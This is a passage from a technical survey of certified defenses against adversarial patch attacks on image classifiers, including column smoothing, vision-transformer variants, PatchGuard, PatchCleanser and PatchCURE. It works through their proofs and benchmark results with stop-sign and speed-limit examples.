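When each of the 32 votes came from a single column of pixels, the vote still gave the right answer for almost three-quarters of the images. Certified accuracy peaked at a band width of four pixels, but a defender who cares more about ordinary driving might prefer eight, which raises clean accuracy by almost 7 points and lowers certified accuracy by about 5. With 11-pixel bands, certification requires the winning label to lead by 30 votes out of 32, and 45% of the images still met that requirement because nearly every band gave the same label. The best width hardly depended on the size of the patch, so a defender can use one trained model for several bounds on patch size.

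On a separate test set, the four-pixel model reached 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy, respectively 36 and 27 points above interval bound propagation. It also trained in about a sixth of the time on the same type of processor. Interval bounds did better on MNIST, where they certified 60.4% of digits, compared with 52.4% for smoothing.

The method also ran on ImageNet, but the results there were poor, with 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against a 42×42 patch.

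Derandomized smoothing does not protect against faint changes spread over the whole image, such as the poster attack on a stop sign, because every band would contain changed pixels. Levine and Feizi tried such an attack on CIFAR-10, and their model was somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended network.

### Why vision transformers suit the method

The weak ImageNet results came partly from the base classifier. Levine and Feizi used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer. The network processes the whole image even when most of it is blank, so many of its units receive no useful input.

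A vision transformer first cuts the image into small squares, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. Its main layers, called self-attention layers, let every token draw directly on every other token. These layers accept any number of tokens, so the model doesn't have to process missing squares.

Salman and colleagues built Smoothed ViT on this property. It splits each ablation into tokens, drops those from fully hidden squares and processes only the rest. A 224×224 image has 196 tokens of 16×16 pixels, but a 25-pixel band touches at most three columns of squares, or 42 tokens. The remaining tokens keep their position encodings, so dropping the blank ones barely changes the predictions. The compute needed for each ablation is roughly proportional to the width of the band.

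With 19-pixel bands and a 32×32 patch on ImageNet, replacing ResNet-50 with a vision transformer of similar size raised clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5% and certified accuracy from 18.3% to 31.6%. Some of that gain came from the band width. When Salman and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50 with 37-pixel bands, it certified 27% of images, which narrowed the gap with the transformer to 6 points.

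On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues' largest transformer, ViT-B, reached 73.2% clean and 38.2% certified accuracy with 37-pixel bands. Narrowing the bands to 19 pixels left certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.3% but lowered clean accuracy to 69.3%, so the sharp trade-off seen on CIFAR-10 did not appear. They describe the clean accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary models, citing an undefended ResNet-50 at 76.1%. The fairer comparison is with an undefended ViT-B, which scores 81.8%, 8.6 points more than the smoothed model with 37-pixel bands.

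Speed improved more than accuracy. A smoothed ResNet-50 took 149.5 seconds to process 1,024 images, while the transformer of similar size took 14.0. Salman and colleagues saved more time by striding, or using only every fifth or tenth band. With 19-pixel bands, a stride of 10 cut ViT-B's time from 31.5 seconds to 3.2, which is about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 takes. Clean accuracy fell by 1 point and certified accuracy by 1.4.

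Striding changes the number of votes at risk, and an assessor should recompute it. If bands start every $t$ columns, a patch touches about

$$\left\lceil \frac{m + s - 1}{t} \right\rceil$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. The appendix by Salman and colleagues prints $\lceil (m + t - 1)/t \rceil$, which leaves out the width of the band. This is probably a misprint, since their results fit the first formula. For patches 23, 32 and 39 pixels wide, 19-pixel bands and a stride of 10, the first formula gives 5, 5 and 6 votes at risk, and the printed one gives 4, 5 and 5. The reported certified accuracy is 36.9% for both smaller patches and drops to 31.4% for the largest.

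Even the first formula can undercount by one vote when bands wrap around the edge and the stride doesn't divide the image width. On a 224-pixel image with a stride of 10, the last band starts at column 220, only four columns before the image wraps back to the start of the first band. A 32-pixel patch on columns 9 to 40 then touches six bands, which start at columns 220, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The published 36.9% seems to assume five, so it may be slightly too high. A stride of 8 or 14 avoids the problem because it divides 224 exactly.

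*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) changes how the base classifier learns. Its defense, ECViT, trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the image as well as name the object. The reconstruction task gets harder in three stages. The network first receives about 60% of the image and must rebuild all of it. It then receives 30% and must rebuild a region twice that size. Finally, it receives a single band and must rebuild the area around it, about 30% of the image.

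ECViT reached 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet with 37-pixel bands and a 32×32 patch. Chen and colleagues report a gain of about 10 points over their own smoothed ViT-B, which certified 31.9%. But Salman and colleagues had certified 38.2% with the same architecture and band width, so the gain over the best earlier version was closer to 3.5 points. Clean accuracy improved more, from 73.2% to 78.6%.

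ECViT also gets several votes from each pass by dividing the image into adjacent bands and restricting self-attention to tokens within the same band. With 37-pixel bands, it needs 37 passes to collect all 224 votes. This cut the time for 1,024 images from 137 to 41 seconds, although the slower model in that comparison also processed the hidden tokens, which Smoothed ViT skips.

ViP, another transformer defense from 2022, by Li and colleagues, had a certified accuracy about 3 points higher than Smoothed ViT's. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists ViP at 70.8% clean and 41.4% certified accuracy with a 32-pixel patch, compared with 69.3% and 38.3% for Smoothed ViT.

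### Voting inside the network

A defense can limit how many votes a patch can affect by running a classifier on hundreds of ablations. It can also use a network with small receptive fields, which produces many local votes in a single pass over the whole image. The usual choice is BagNet, a convolutional network. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defense for object detectors, lists BagNet versions with receptive fields 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide.

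The counting is the same as for strided blocks. If 17-pixel squares start every 8 pixels on a 224-pixel image, there are 26 positions in each direction, or 676 in total. A 32-pixel patch touches at most six positions in each direction, so it can corrupt 36 of the 676 features, or about 5%. With 25-pixel columns, the same patch can affect a quarter of the votes.

A small receptive field is not enough, however, because each feature contributes a score, not just one vote. In the earlier example with 49 positions, the four under the patch made "Speed Limit 45" beat "stop" by 200 points to 90. Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, caps the score from each position. With a cap of 5 points, the patch would add only 20 points to "Speed Limit 45", and "stop" would win.

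*PatchGuard* instead removes the suspicious evidence through robust masking. For each label, the defense finds the window of neighbouring positions with the most evidence for that label, using a window as large as the area a patch can corrupt. It discards the window if its evidence is abnormally strong, then adds up the rest. In the example, the four corrupted positions form a 2×2 window, and discarding it reduces "Speed Limit 45" from 200 points to 0. If the defense also discards a window for "stop", that label loses only 8 of its 90 points.

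The proof is easiest to follow for a version that always discards each label's strongest window and allows no negative scores. Let $P$ be the window under the patch. For a wrong label, the discarded window holds at least as much evidence as $P$, so the label keeps no more evidence than it had outside $P$ before the attack. The attacker can still erase all evidence for the correct label inside $P$, and masking may then remove the strongest remaining window. If the correct label's remaining evidence still exceeds every wrong label's total outside $P$, for every possible position of $P$, the image is safe.

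The same masking can be applied to the votes from column ablations. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2025 that this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1.5 points over plain column smoothing.

Robust masking depends heavily on the estimated patch size, because a patch larger than the window leaves corrupted features outside it. Salman and colleagues call the guarantee brittle for this reason. On ImageNet, they report that PatchGuard set up for a 2% patch certifies 26.0% of images against a patch of that size and none against a 3% patch, while Smoothed ViT with 19-pixel bands drops only from 38.3% to 34.3%. Robust masking also has only limited robustness against several patches at once, according to DetectorGuard's evaluation. These weaknesses are more serious for road signs than the benchmark figures suggest, because a sign may carry several stickers of unknown size.

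BagCert, from *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) by Metzen and Yatsura, also uses a network with a small receptive field. Its training directly increases the margin used for certification, much as Chiang and colleagues trained their network on interval margins. On CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 patch, Chen and colleagues list BagCert at 64.9% certified accuracy, PatchGuard at 57.7% and Clipped BagNet at 9.3%. BagCert also handles long, thin patches in either direction, because its receptive fields are small squares, which do not favour vertical shapes as columns do.

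BagCert did not keep its advantage over PatchGuard when tested on ImageNet. With a 2% patch, BagCert certified 23.0% of images, PatchGuard 26.0% and Clipped BagNet 7.1%. Their clean accuracies were between 46% and 55%, more than 20 points below an undefended ResNet-50.

### What small views cannot tell apart

All of these methods need votes based on small parts of the image, because a patch anywhere could change a vote based on the whole image. But a small part often doesn't identify the object. A 17-pixel square covers less than 6 cm of the 75 cm stop sign, and many such squares show only red paint. Better training can help a model use more of the information in each view, but it can't add any.

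Speed limit signs illustrate how strict this limit can be. Suppose photographs of "Speed Limit 35" and "Speed Limit 45" are identical except for the first digit, which takes up 75 of the 224 columns. With 25-pixel bands, 99 ablations include part of that digit. The other 125 are the same for both signs and must produce the same votes. If "35" leads "45" by $k$ among those votes, then the lead for "35" on the first sign is at most $99 + k$, and the lead for "45" on the second is at most $99 - k$. These add up to 198, but certifying both signs against a 32-pixel patch requires a lead of 112 on each, or 224 in total. At least one of the signs therefore cannot be certified, however good the base classifier is.

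In general, column voting can certify both signs only if they differ over at least

$$2m + s - 1$$

columns. For this patch and band width that is 88 pixels, or 39% of the crop's width. The finer check for each patch position doesn't remove the limit.

A method other than column voting could in principle certify both signs. They differ in 75 columns, so an attacker who controls 32 columns of each, 64 in total, can't make the two images identical. A stop sign is easier for column voting because its colour, shape and lettering differ from a speed limit sign's across the whole width.

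### Smoothing since 2025

Certified accuracy from smoothing has hardly changed since 2022. The newest smoothing defense in *MRCert*, a 2024 method called VOT, has 71.4% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch, about the same as ViP. Zhou and colleagues also tested PatchCURE, a defense based on masks that hide only small parts of the image, and it reached 81.4% clean and 53.4% certified accuracy. Both defenses used the same underlying network, so most of the gap must come from how each defense uses it. On ImageNette the gap was smaller, at 3 points of clean and 6 points of certified accuracy.

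*Filtered-ViT* (2025), which proposes a defense against several patches, criticises derandomized smoothing for its loss of accuracy, extra computation and assumptions about patch size and placement. The criticism about placement is fair for patches scattered over the image, because each one that falls in new columns puts another set of votes at risk, but the certificate does cover every position of a single patch.

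Recent work has also extended the vote count to systems that return a ranked list of labels. CostCert, a method by Zhou, Wang and colleagues, calculates how many extra votes an attacker would need to push the correct label out of the top $k$. With a 96-pixel patch, it certified that the correct label would stay in the top $k$ for up to 57.3% of images, while PatchGuard certified none. The benefit grows with $k$, so the method suits product search better than a vehicle that must act on one reading of a sign.

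Voting does have an advantage over PatchCURE that matters on the road. The vote lead can be checked without knowing the correct label, even on an image that may already carry a patch. If the lead is large enough, every image that differs from this one by a single patch gets the same label, including the clean original. But an attacker can usually prevent such a certificate by reducing the lead. With a 32-pixel patch, VOT could guarantee that the certificate would survive any attack for only 12.1% of ImageNet images.

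## How double masking recovers the correct label

Masking defenses hide only a small part of the picture, leaving more of the sign visible than a narrow band, which often shows too little to identify it. If a defender covers one square of a stop-sign crop and the patch lies under it, the result looks like a slightly damaged stop sign, which an ordinary classifier will usually label correctly. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can slide the square across the crop and classify the image at each position. If the square is large enough and the steps are small enough, at least one of these views will be free of the patch.

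It is hard to tell which view hides the patch. With 36 positions, the attacker's pixels may still be visible in 35 views, and the attacker can tune them so that all 35 get the same wrong label, which a majority vote would then return. Trusting the one view that disagrees is also unreliable, because the attacker can create several disagreeing views with different labels. On a clean sign, the view that disagrees may be the one in which the square hid something important.

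PatchCleanser, the defense by Xiang and colleagues, finds the correct label by adding a second square mask in different positions. If the first mask hides the patch, only the real sign is still visible, and hiding a little more of it should not change the label. If the first mask misses the patch, the second will hide it in some position, and the label should then change to the correct one.

### Two rounds of masks

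The defense needs a classifier, which can be of any kind, and a covering mask set. This is a set of masks such that any patch within the patch bound is fully hidden by at least one of them. It then works as follows:

1. Apply each mask to the image in turn and classify the result. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label, called the majority. Every mask that produced a different label is a dissenter.
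3. Take a dissenter, leave its mask in place, add each mask in the set as a second mask, and classify again. If all these labels agree, return the dissenter's label. If they don't, discard the dissenter and go on to the next.
4. If no dissenter passes, return the majority label.

Suppose a 224-pixel crop of a stop sign carries a 32-pixel patch on columns 100 to 131 and rows 150 to 181, counting from zero. The defender uses 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and 64 high. In the first round, 33 masks leave enough of the patch visible for the classifier to answer "Speed Limit 45", which becomes the majority. The other three masks are dissenters:

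| First mask | Patch still visible | First-round label | Labels with a second mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns 99–162, rows 160–223 | Top 10 rows | "Yield" | "Yield" and "stop" | Discard |
| Columns 66–129, rows 132–195 | Right-hand 2 columns | "Stop" | "Stop" and "Speed Limit 45" | Discard |
| Columns 99–162, rows 132–195 | None | "Stop" | "Stop" all 36 times | Return "stop" |

The defense rejects the dissenting label "yield" because one of the second masks hides the whole patch and changes the label back to "stop". The next dissenting label is "stop", which is correct, but its first mask leaves two columns of the patch uncovered. When a second mask covers some of the lettering, those two columns are enough to change the label, so the defense rejects this one too. For the last dissenting label, also "stop", the first mask covers the whole patch and no second mask changes the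 label. The defense therefore returns "stop", even though 33 of the 36 first-round labels were "Speed Limit 45".

A weaker patch might fool the classifier in only five views. "Stop" would then be the majority label, those five views would all fail the second round, and the defense would return "stop" in the last step.

### Building the masks

The mask set must cover every possible patch position but be small enough to use. In a 224×224 image, a 32-pixel square patch can start at any of $224 - 32 + 1 = 193$ columns and as many rows, so one mask per position would require 37,249 masks. Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks, and choose the mask size based on how many masks the defender has the compute to evaluate.

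Consider the columns first. A mask of width $m$ that starts at column $i$ fully hides a patch of width $p$ if the patch starts anywhere from $i$ to $i + m - p$. That makes $m - p + 1$ starting positions. If neighbouring masks start $s$ columns apart, there is no gap as long as $m - p + 1$ is at least $s$. For an image $n$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each axis, this gives

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

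With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the stride $s$ is 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the mask width $m$ is 64. The first five masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132. A mask starting at column 165 would extend past the image, so the last mask starts at column 160 and ends at the right edge.

| Columns hidden | Starting columns of the patches it fully hides |
|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33–96 | 33–65 |
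| 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160–223 | 160–192 |

The right-hand column runs from 0 to 192 without a gap, so the six masks cover every horizontal position of the patch. The same six intervals work for the rows. Pairing each column interval with each row interval gives 36 square masks, and any 32-pixel patch lies entirely under at least one of them. A 33-pixel patch starting at column 32 would stick out of both the first mask and the second.

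An assessor can repeat this check for any mask set in a few lines of code. The check matters because the proof depends on it, and the certified accuracy would look normal even if a mask were missing. The same procedure works for other patch shapes or several patches, using a different mask set.

### The condition and the proof

Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ the clean image, $y$ its correct label and $M$ the covering mask set. Each mask is a grid with 0 at the pixels it hides and 1 elsewhere. Xiang and colleagues say that the classifier has two-mask correctness on $x$ if

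$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every } m_0, m_1 \in M.$$

The two masks may be the same, so the condition also requires the correct label when any one mask is applied alone. If the condition holds, the theorem guarantees that PatchCleanser returns $y$ for the clean image and for every version of it with a patch inside the bound.

To prove it, let $x'$ be an attacked version and $m^*$ a mask that hides the whole patch. The images $x$ and $x'$ differ only under the patch, so once $m^*$ is in place they are identical. Therefore

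$$F(x' \odot m^* \odot m) = F(x \odot m^* \odot m) = y \quad \text{for every } m \in M.$$

The algorithm can return a label in three ways.

- **All first-round labels agree.** The label under $m^*$ alone is among them, and it is $y$. So the agreed label is $y$.
- **A dissenter passes the second round.** Its second masks include $m^*$, which produces the label $y$. Since all the second-round labels agree, the dissenter's label must also be $y$.
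- **No dissenter passes, and the algorithm returns the majority.** Suppose the majority were a wrong label. Then $m^*$, whose label is $y$, would be a dissenter. All its second-round labels are $y$, so it would have passed, which contradicts the assumption. The majority is therefore $y$.

The proof doesn't depend on how common the majority label is, so the guarantee would still hold if the defense chose any first-round label as its default and tested all the others. This is why the defense can recover the correct label even when an attack controls 35 of 36 views, whereas an attacker who controls most of the votes defeats derandomized smoothing.

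In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a second round that falls back on the majority label if more than one dissenter passes. Taken literally, this rule would break the proof. If a patch starts at column 162, the masks at columns 132 and 160 can both hide it. Two dissenters would then pass with the label "stop", and the defense would return the majority label, "Speed Limit 45". The wording is probably loose, since Saha, Yu and colleagues say they follow PatchCleanser's procedure. It doesn't affect their certified accuracies, which come from the two-mask condition, but an engineer who implemented the defense as described would lose the guarantee.

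To certify an image, the evaluator classifies it under every pair of masks and compares the results with the correct label. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, for a total of 666 combinations. Two masks that don't overlap hide 16.3% of the crop.

Fewer masks mean less work, but each must be larger. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, the formulas give:

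| Masks per axis | Mask width | Images to classify | Most that two masks can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 pixels | 10 | 63% |
| 3 | 96 pixels | 45 | 37% |
| 4 | 80 pixels | 136 | 26% |
| 6 | 64 pixels | 666 | 16% |
| 193 | 32 pixels | about 694 million | 4% |

An image that fails the condition may still be safe. Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, while PatchCleanser correctly labeled 69.9% under the stronger of two attacks they tried. They computed the patches against the undefended classifier, so an attack designed for PatchCleanser might have lowered the second figure.

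The check is also meant for clean images. Zhou and colleagues prove that an attacked copy of a certified image fails the check whenever the patch changes the label the classifier gives without a mask.

### Signs that two masks can erase

An image is certified only if all 666 of its masked copies are labeled correctly. If each label had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, only about 51% of images would be certified. Real errors cluster where the masks hide the part of the image that distinguishes one label from another, so they are far from independent.

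Suppose two photographs, one of a "Speed Limit 30" sign and one of a "Speed Limit 80" sign, are identical except for the first digit, which fills columns 66 to 109 and rows 76 to 147 of the 224-pixel crop. One of the 36 masks hides rows 66 to 129 of columns 66 to 129, and another hides rows 99 to 162 of the same columns. Together they cover rows 66 to 162, so they hide the whole digit.

The two masked photographs are now identical, so any classifier must give them the same label. That label can't be correct for both the 30 sign and the 80 sign, so at least one of them fails the condition. As with column voting, PatchCleanser can certify at most one of them, however good the classifier is.

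Some of these failures would affect any recovery defense. If an attacker puts one patch on each of two signs, and the patches together cover every difference between the signs, the two pictures can be made identical. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in two strokes on the left, which two 32-pixel patches could probably cover.

Other failures happen only because the masks are larger than the patches. A 6 and a 7 differ across the full width and height of the digit, here 44×72 pixels, which is too large an area for two 32-pixel patches to cover. Two 64-pixel masks can still hide the whole digit, so PatchCleanser can't certify both a 60 sign and a 70 sign, even though another defense might. Using 17 masks per axis would help, because each mask would be 43 pixels wide and no two could hide the whole digit, but the evaluator would have to classify 41,905 masked images for each sign.

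Tests on real sign photographs show the same problem. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (43 classes), using 36 masks and allowing a patch that covers 2.4% of the crop. With ordinary training, a small network without the defense correctly labelled 97.9% of 2,000 clean test signs, but PatchCleanser certified only 1.7%. The corresponding figures for a ResNet-50 were 99.2% and 4.8%.

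A single mask at the border of the crop left the small network's error at about 3%, but each of the four masks over the centre raised it to between 50% and 59%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test could be certified, because the 30, 50 and 80 signs looked alike without their digits.

The masks can also cause mistakes when there is no attack. If a mask makes a clean 80 sign look like a 30, and no second mask changes the label, the defense returns "30". This probably explains why PatchCleanser lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 96.1%.

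Small objects in general photographs are vulnerable for the same reason. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was generally higher for larger objects, and that a 32-pixel square could completely cover some objects. Other factors also matter. PatchCleanser certified every test image of hamsters but only 4% of the images of the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed that resembles several others in the dataset.

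The problem is worse in scenes with many objects. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) adapted the method to photographs that may have several correct labels. It runs double masking separately for each class, with "present" and "absent" as the possible answers. The paper tested this on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. The defended model's average precision, a score that combines false alarms and missed objects, was 85.3% on clean photographs, and the certified lower bound was 44.9%. Jacob and colleagues think the likely reason for the gap is that the certification check is sensitive to hidden objects, and that the many small objects in the dataset make this worse.

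### Training on masked images

Two masks rarely hide all the features that identify an object. On a stop sign, they may cover the lettering but leave the red colour and eight-sided outline, which are enough to identify it. An ordinary classifier may still fail because its training photographs contained few signs with large squares missing. Training it on masked images can fix this kind of failure. The proof holds for any classifier, so the evaluator only has to run the two-mask check on the retrained one.

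Xiang and colleagues used an existing technique called Cutout. During training, they covered each 224-pixel image with two 128-pixel squares at random positions. The squares are much larger than the 64-pixel masks used for certification.

Cutout made the largest difference on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. With a vision transformer and a 2.4% patch, certified accuracy rose from 18.4% to 71.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 96.3% to 97.8%. A ResNet's certified accuracy rose even more, from 0.9% to 65.3%. These results are encouraging for speed-limit signs, although each SVHN image has a single digit at its centre, which fills more of the image than a digit on a sign would.

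Training with random squares is weak because most of them land in harmless places, while certification depends on the worst pair of masks. Saha and colleagues noticed that classifiers trained with random squares often failed on pairs that left the object partly visible and recognisable. They therefore looked for the pair of masks that gave each training image the highest loss (the error score that training is meant to reduce) and trained on the image with those masks applied.

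Trying every pair of masks would take 666 passes through the network for each training image. Greedy Cutout instead tries all 36 masks, keeps the one with the highest loss in place, and then tries adding each of the other 35. This takes 71 passes and usually finds a difficult pair, but not always the worst one.

A faster version uses two sizes of mask. For a 3% patch, which is 39 pixels wide, the defender can use nine masks of 100 pixels or 36 masks of 69 pixels. The sizes fit together so that four overlapping small masks cover exactly the same area as one large one. The search works as follows:

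1. Try the nine large masks and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Try the four small masks that make up that large one, and keep the worst.
3. Leave the small mask in place and repeat both steps to find the second mask.

Each of the two rounds takes 13 passes, for a total of 26. The search produces two training images, one with a pair of large masks and one with a pair of small masks.

The table shows certified accuracy for the same type of vision transformer, with 36 masks and a 2% patch for ImageNet and ImageNette or a 2.4% patch for the other datasets. CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes. The first two columns of results come from Xiang and colleagues, and the last two come from Saha and colleagues, who repeated the Cutout training and compared it with the two-size version of Greedy Cutout.

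| Dataset | No masks in training | Random Cutout | Random Cutout, repeated | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.4% | 62.1% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| ImageNette | 94.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 89.1% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.2% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| SVHN | 18.4% | 71.7% | 67.5% | 76.8% |

Greedy Cutout did best on every dataset, but its advantage is smaller when compared with the Cutout results that Xiang and colleagues originally published. On SVHN, it gained 9 points over the repeated run but only 5 over the published figure. On ImageNet, it gained 2 points over the repeated run and 1 over the published figure. The improvement was larger for wider patches. With a 3% patch on ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0%. On the smaller datasets, clean accuracy barely changed.

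Most of the gain comes from the choice of masks. When Saha and colleagues trained a ResNet on random pairs of the certification masks, it certified 50.3% of ImageNet images against a 3% patch, no better than the 50.9% from random Cutout. Placing the masks over the regions that seemed most important to the network's prediction gave 51.1%, while Greedy Cutout gave 56.6%.

Training on the worst pair of masks from a full search was expected to be close to the best possible strategy. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, however, the full search over 36 masks gave 89.5%, less than the 92.0% from Greedy Cutout. This may be because the worst pair often hides the object completely, leaving the network little to learn from.

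For road signs, Saxena and colleagues tried a simpler method they call mask-aware training. They covered every training image with a random pair of the 36 certification masks. Half the time, they drew one mask of the pair from the 16 in the middle of the grid, where the small network had made most of its errors. Certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for the small network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for the ResNet-50. With the defense running, the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

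These gains are large partly because the baseline was weak. Saxena and colleagues label it "original PatchCleanser", but they trained its classifier without any masks, whereas Xiang and colleagues used Cutout by default. Saxena and colleagues didn't test Cutout or Greedy Cutout on the signs, and they trained each network only once. Random certification masks did no better than Cutout in experiments by Saha and colleagues, so ordinary Cutout might have achieved much of the same improvement.

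The overall figure may also hide a large difference between types of sign. The ResNet-50 result amounts to 1,200 certified signs out of 2,000, and the test set contained 1,349 signs that were not speed limits. PatchCleanser could therefore have reached 60% without certifying any speed limits. Saxena and colleagues don't report certified accuracy by class after mask-aware training, so an assessor would need to measure it separately for speed limits, where two masks can cover the only difference between two signs.

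## Faster masking methods and whether their proofs hold

Double masking runs the classifier again for every masked copy of an image. That takes 36 runs for a clean sign if every copy gets the same label, and up to 666 if the labels differ. Two methods reduce this work and keep a valid proof. A third, CertMask, claims to be both faster and much stronger, but its theorems cover only where the masks go, not the label the defense returns.

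### Masking features instead of pixels

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) saves time by running the first part of the network only once, which turns the image into a grid of internal features. It then applies its masks to this grid, so only the remaining layers have to run again for each mask.

This would not work with an ordinary vision transformer, because a single self-attention layer can let the patch change every feature, and a small mask could not cover them all. PatchCURE therefore divides the 196 tokens into groups and, in the layers before the split, lets each token attend only to tokens in its own group. The patch can then change features only in the groups it touches. The layers after the split use ordinary attention, so they can relate distant parts of the sign.

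The defender has to know how many groups a patch can touch, which can be calculated with the formula for strided bands in derandomized smoothing. If the groups are vertical bands 32 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch touches at most two of the seven bands. A mask must therefore hide two neighbouring bands, and it has six possible positions.

The proof has two steps. First, any patch within the bound changes the feature grid only inside a window of known size. Second, the double-masking proof applies to this grid as it does to an image, with pairs of feature masks in place of pairs of pixel masks. The theorem assumes that the code calculates the window correctly. If the calculated window is one group too small, or if any layer before the split passes information between groups, the guarantee no longer holds.

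### What PatchCURE trades for speed

Xiang and colleagues built PatchCURE on ViT-B and could place the split before, between or after its 12 attention layers. They tested it on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. On the same workstation graphics card, an undefended ViT-B reached 83.7% clean accuracy and processed 191.7 images per second.

| Layers before the split | Shape of each group | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
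|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 32-pixel bands | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 12 | 16-pixel bands | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| 12 | 32-pixel squares | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| 9 | 32-pixel bands | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 32-pixel bands | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 0 | 32-pixel bands | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| 0 | 16-pixel bands | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| 0 | 32-pixel squares | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The fastest version is almost as fast as the undefended network, because only an averaging step and one simple layer remain after the split. The slowest is essentially PatchCleanser, which certified 61.1% at 2.1 images per second in the same tests. (PatchCleanser's better-known figure of 62.1% comes from a network that had extra training data.)

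The position of the split, which Xiang and colleagues call the most important setting, is the most important one for speed but has little effect on certified accuracy. With 32-pixel bands, moving the split from the end of the network to the start reduces speed by 90% and raises certified accuracy by only 3.6 points. Changing the bands to squares, with the split at the start, raises it by 13.8 points.

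The likely reason is that two square masks hide less of the picture than two band masks. Two band masks can cover four of the seven bands, or 57% of the picture, while two square masks, each covering a 2×2 block of the 49 groups, hide at most 16%. But the square mask has 36 positions to try instead of six. With the split at the end, squares barely help, because each feature is computed from only a 32-pixel square and no later layer can relate one square to another.

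Bands are a poor choice for speed limit signs. In the earlier example, the first digit of "Speed Limit 30" and "Speed Limit 80" filled columns 66 to 109. Two neighbouring bands cover columns 64 to 127, so a single mask removes the whole digit, and PatchCURE cannot certify both signs. Bands also did poorly on the house-number digits in SVHN. With 32-pixel bands and six layers before the split, PatchCURE certified 33.8% of them, while PatchCleanser certified 71.7% against a slightly larger patch. Differences in training may explain part of that gap.

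Bands also work poorly against larger patches. A 64-pixel patch can touch three bands, so two masks may hide six of the seven bands. Of the versions that Xiang and colleagues tested on larger patches, the one with 32-pixel bands and all 12 layers before the split lost certified accuracy fastest.

A developer can also improve accuracy by using a bigger network and leaving the split at the end. A larger transformer with 32-pixel bands reached 80.3% clean and 47.7% certified accuracy at 58.0 images per second. These results are close to those of ViT-B with the split after the ninth layer, but the larger network needed 1,203 megabytes of memory instead of 516.

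All these speeds are for clean images. An attack can trigger the second round of masks, which slows the versions with an early split but hardly affects those with a late one. Xiang and colleagues describe their hardware as closer to a cloud server than to a vehicle's computer and leave tests on small embedded devices to future work.

### Settling disagreements one pair at a time

An appendix to the PatchCleanser paper describes another way to save time, called challenger masking. It keeps the full-size classifier and the pixel masks but changes the second round. When the first-round labels disagree, the defense proceeds as follows:

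1. Pick one mask at random as the current candidate.
2. Pick a challenger, which is any remaining mask that gave a different label.
3. Apply both masks together and classify the image.
4. If the result matches the challenger's label, discard the candidate and put the challenger in its place. Otherwise, discard the challenger.
5. Repeat from step 2 until only one label remains, and return it.

Each comparison takes one run of the classifier and removes one mask. With 36 masks, the defense needs at most 35 comparisons after the first round, for a total of at most 71 runs.

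The proof uses the same two-mask condition as double masking. Under this condition, if a mask hides the whole patch, adding any second mask gives the correct label. The first mask therefore wins every comparison, whether as candidate or challenger, so it is never discarded and its label is the one that remains.

Challenger masking loses some clean accuracy. Suppose one mask makes a clean "80" sign look like "30", and adding a second mask makes it look like "50". Double masking finds two different labels in the second round and discards the "30". In challenger masking, if the "30" mask is the current candidate, the result "50" doesn't match the challenger's "80", so the challenger loses and the incorrect "30" remains the candidate label. Xiang and colleagues kept double masking as their main method because they prioritized accuracy.

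Both methods have the same certified accuracy because they rely on the same condition. Certification is no faster, since the evaluator still has to classify all 666 masked copies of each test image, although the vehicle has to classify at most 71.

### One round of masks

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim to remove the second round of masking. Their masks overlap heavily because at least $k$ of them must each hide the patch, wherever it is. In the main experiments $k$ is 6, so at least six masked views should be free of the patch.

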